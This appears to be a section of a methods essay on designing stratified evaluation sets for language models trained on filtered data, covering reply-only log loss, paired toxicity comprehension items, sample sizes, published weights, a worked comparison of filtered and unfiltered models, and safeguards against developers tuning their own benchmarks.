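| Material | Examples | Measure | Desired result |
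|---|---|---|---|
| Language to write | Explanations, emails, advice and conversation, in several dialects | Log loss on the reply, or judged quality | As good as possible |
| Language to understand but not write | Hate speech under moderation, historical propaganda, posts that counterspeech must answer | Classification and comprehension questions | High accuracy |
| Knowledge to lack | Questions on a removed subject | Accuracy, reported separately | Close to guessing |

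**Language to write.** Real requests contain abuse too, so one might expect a test drawn from usage logs to reward abusive models again. It does not have to, because the tester can score only the reply. For a request *x* and a reply of *n* tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the loss is

$$L_{\text{reply}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

An insult in the request is part of *x*. The model has to respond to it sensibly but gets no credit for predicting it.

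The replies in the logs are a poor reference, because an existing chatbot wrote them and the test would reward models for sounding like that chatbot. Several people should write the reference replies independently, including speakers of each dialect. Even then, loss is mainly suitable for comparing base models, such as one trained with a filter and one trained without it. A preference-trained model may give an excellent answer in words that none of the writers chose. It makes more sense to have people compare these models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. A language model can do some of the judging if its judgments agree with people's on a sample. The judges should also record how often each model is abusive.

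An aligned model needs to understand some language that it should not write. A moderator's assistant has to tell a threat from a quotation of one, and a history student may ask whom a propaganda speech blames for a defeat. A model may well have to write counterspeech, which challenges hateful posts, but it first has to understand the post. Questions about such texts can test this understanding without requiring the model to give hateful text a high probability.

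The best test items come in pairs that use similar words for different purposes, such as a slur in an attack and the same slur reclaimed by a member of the group it targets. A model that reacts only to words will get one item in each pair wrong. Welbl and colleagues recommend defining subtypes of toxicity and building a separate test set for each. People should supply the labels because automated scores can be unreliable across dialects. Welbl and colleagues found that the Perspective API rated a filtered model's continuations of tweets in African-American English as toxic more often than its continuations of White-aligned tweets, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both.

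Deleting ugly text from a test hides failures on dialect and moderation. A word list would delete harmless dialect along with the abuse, and nobody would notice that the model had become worse at handling both. The test set described here keeps dialect in the loss score and uses abusive text as material for questions. Questions are coarser than log loss and can miss a gradual decline, so a tester can also keep the loss on abusive text as a diagnostic outside the main score, as Paloma does with its fringe forums.

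The sorting has to depend on the situation as well as the words. A novelist may ask for a cruel line of dialogue, and the developer has to decide whether the model should write it. If it should, the same sentence can be one the model should write in a story but only needs to understand in a forum.

**Knowledge to lack.** A low score is the goal here, but a model that has learned very little of anything also scores low. The score is therefore informative only when compared with that of an otherwise identical unfiltered model and with the filtered model's score on neighboring subjects, as in the biology and medicine experiments described earlier. The tester should not subtract this score from the total, because that would give a generally weak model extra points for its ignorance.

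Refusals belong in a separate column for all question strata. A model that declines to classify a hateful post may understand it perfectly well.

### How many items each stratum needs

Biber's sample-size formula also works for the gap between two models. The tester scores both models on the same documents and takes the difference for each one. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, and the tester wants to know the average gap to within 0.02 nats with 95 percent confidence. The number of documents is

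$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.3}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 865$$

On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, random guessing scores 25 percent on average, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. A filtered model that scores 27 percent on a removed subject is therefore indistinguishable from one that guesses.

A stratum's size should not simply follow its weight. If a dialect has a weight of 2 percent and the test has 5,000 documents, a proportional sample contains 100 of them, and the margin for that dialect grows to 0.06 nats. That is large enough to hide many of the dialect gaps reported earlier. The tester can collect 865 documents anyway and still give them a weight of 2 percent. If stratum *k* has weight *w*ₖ, standard deviation *s*ₖ and *n*ₖ documents, the standard error of the overall gap is

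$$\text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\, s_k^2}{n_k}}$$

Adding documents to a small stratum reduces this error. With a fixed budget, this leaves fewer documents for larger strata, so the overall score becomes somewhat less precise, but the dialect score becomes usable. Any statistical comparison would improve on current practice, since Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16 percent of benchmarks.

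### Choosing and publishing the weights

If a test set is weighted by usage, its builders still have to choose what to count. Among work conversations with Claude, those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Weighting by tokens instead of conversations would therefore increase the weight of apps relative to explanations at least fifteenfold. Counting users would give a third set of weights. Frequency also doesn't account for harm, so questions about a medicine may deserve more weight than recipes even if people ask for recipes more often.

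No formula resolves this, so the tester should publish enough for others to disagree productively:

- the purpose of the model and the population it implies
- the definition, source, date and size of every stratum
- each model's score and margin of error on every stratum
- the chosen weights, with reasons, and the date on which the tester fixed them
- the range of other weights that a reasonable person might choose

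The last item allows a simple check. The overall gap between two models is a weighted sum, so across any range of weights it is largest and smallest at the range's extremes. A model that wins at every extreme therefore wins for all the weights in between, and a model that is better on every stratum wins whatever the weights are. If the winner differs between extremes, the tester should publish the weights at which it changes and call the ranking undecided.

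### An example with two models

The losses that Welbl and colleagues measured can serve as an example. Their most strictly filtered model has 1.4 billion parameters. It loses 2.47 nats per token on text with low toxicity and 3.52 on highly toxic text. An unfiltered model with 417 million parameters loses 2.55 and 2.91. Suppose a test contains only these two strata, and a share *q* of it is toxic. The models tie when the filtered model's advantage on civil text equals its disadvantage on toxic text:

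$$(1-q)(2.55-2.47) = q\,(3.52-2.91), \qquad q = \frac{0.08}{0.69} \approx 0.116$$

| Toxic share of the test | Filtered model, 1.4 billion | Unfiltered model, 417 million | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.470 | 2.550 | Filtered |
| 5% | 2.523 | 2.568 | Filtered |
| 10% | 2.575 | 2.586 | Filtered |
| 20% | 2.680 | 2.622 | Unfiltered |
| 50% | 2.995 | 2.730 | Unfiltered |

The smaller model wins once toxic text exceeds about 12 percent of the test. The published losses have only two decimals, so the exact threshold could be between 10 and 13 percent. If reasonable weights for toxic text ran from 0 to 10 percent, the filtered model would probably win throughout. If they ran to 20 percent, the ranking would depend on the weight chosen.

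The choice of strata matters more than these weights. The example leaves out text with toxicity scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which makes up 42 percent of C4's documents and is mostly harmless. The two models have about the same loss on C4 as a whole. For that to be so, the filtered model must do worse on the missing stratum by some amount *d*:

$$0.57 \times (-0.08) + 0.42\,d + 0.006 \times 0.61 \approx 0, \qquad d \approx 0.10$$

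This estimate is rough because the shares count documents rather than tokens. If it is right, the smaller model scores better even on a test with no highly toxic text, provided the middle stratum makes up more than about 44 percent of the test. Most of the text in that stratum is language the model should be able to write, so leaving it out would make the filter look better than it is.

The unfiltered model did better than the filtered model of the same size on both strata, so no reweighting would put the filtered model ahead. The strict filter does make the model worse on civil text. A test with suitable strata keeps the toxic text from exaggerating that loss, and the rate of abuse in the models' replies shows what the developer gained by filtering.

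### Comparing models with a single number

Buyers and developers often need to pick one model, and a table with thirty rows does not settle the choice. People also tend to ignore separate scores, as Kalai and colleagues argued about tests for invented facts. The headline score therefore has to be sound on its own.

Averaging all the results is a bad way to get a single score, because nats and percentage points are different units and a low score is good in some strata and bad in others. An alternative is to exclude models that fail fixed limits on the other strata, then rank the rest only on the language they should write. For example, a developer choosing a moderation assistant might require at least 90 percent accuracy on hateful and quoted text, and no more than 30 percent on questions about a removed subject. The limits are as debatable as weights, but they exclude a model that fails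 to recognize threats even if it writes good emails.

The weights within the language still have to be set. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a complex ability separately, but accept that combining them can be useful when no single measure is adequate. Publishing the average alongside its component scores satisfies both points.

### Matching the test to the training data

The closest precedent for adapting a test to a model's training data is the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child encounters. Its corpora have at most 100 million words, and about 56 percent of the text is transcribed or scripted speech. Standard tests contain words that such a model may never have seen, so the organizers dropped every test item containing a word that occurs fewer than two times in the 10-million-word version of the corpus (*Findings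 of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a similar rule, based on the words that two training corpora had in common.

The same principle applies here, since a test should not penalize a model for lacking material that its designers deliberately withheld. But removing test items because their words are missing from the training data would be dangerous for filtered models. If a blocklist had removed every page with the word "gay", this rule would remove every test item about gay people, and the score would not show the filter's worst collateral damage. In BabyLM, the same items count for everyone in the main tracks, and the missing words are mostly a side effect of the corpus's small size. With a safety filter, words are missing because of the developer's choices, which are sometimes mistaken. Exclusions should therefore be based on the developer's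 published statement of what the model should lack, never on which words are missing from its training data.

Matching vocabulary also doesn't ensure that a model has learned the facts a test requires. A model may have read "virus" a thousand times without learning how vaccines work. And scores on the shortened tests are no longer comparable with scores on the full ones.

*LongTail-Swap* (2025) takes an approach that suits aligned models better. It builds test items from the word distribution of the BabyLM corpora and reports accuracy separately for words of different frequency. This keeps rare words in the test and shows at what frequency a model starts to fail. A developer could do the same with words that a filter made rarer, comparing accuracy on those it removed almost completely with accuracy on those it removed only occasionally.

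### Who chooses the strata

A developer who picks the strata, writes the reference replies and sets the weights is grading their own work. Publishing everything makes manipulation easier to detect but doesn't prevent it, because a developer can try ten sets of strata in private and publish the one that gives their model the best score. Fixing the design before training the final model helps only if someone outside the company holds a dated copy of it.

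As another safeguard, BabyLM's organizers announced three additional evaluation tasks only two weeks before the deadline for results, so that teams could not fit their models to them. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists a hidden task in the 2026 challenge too, a set of questions on physical common sense. An outside body could likewise hold back some strata of the test set for an aligned model, especially the dialects and the subjects closely related to a removed one, because a developer has the most to hide there.

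That body would need its own sample of requests. The companies hold the largest logs, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that company reports give only summary statistics in fixed categories, so outsiders cannot sort the conversations differently. In their own study, participants exported their ChatGPT conversations, a program on their computers removed names and contact details, and the researchers received the full conversations. A sample of 1,252 paid volunteers cannot replace a company's logs, but it is large enough to reveal uses missing from a developer's list of strata.
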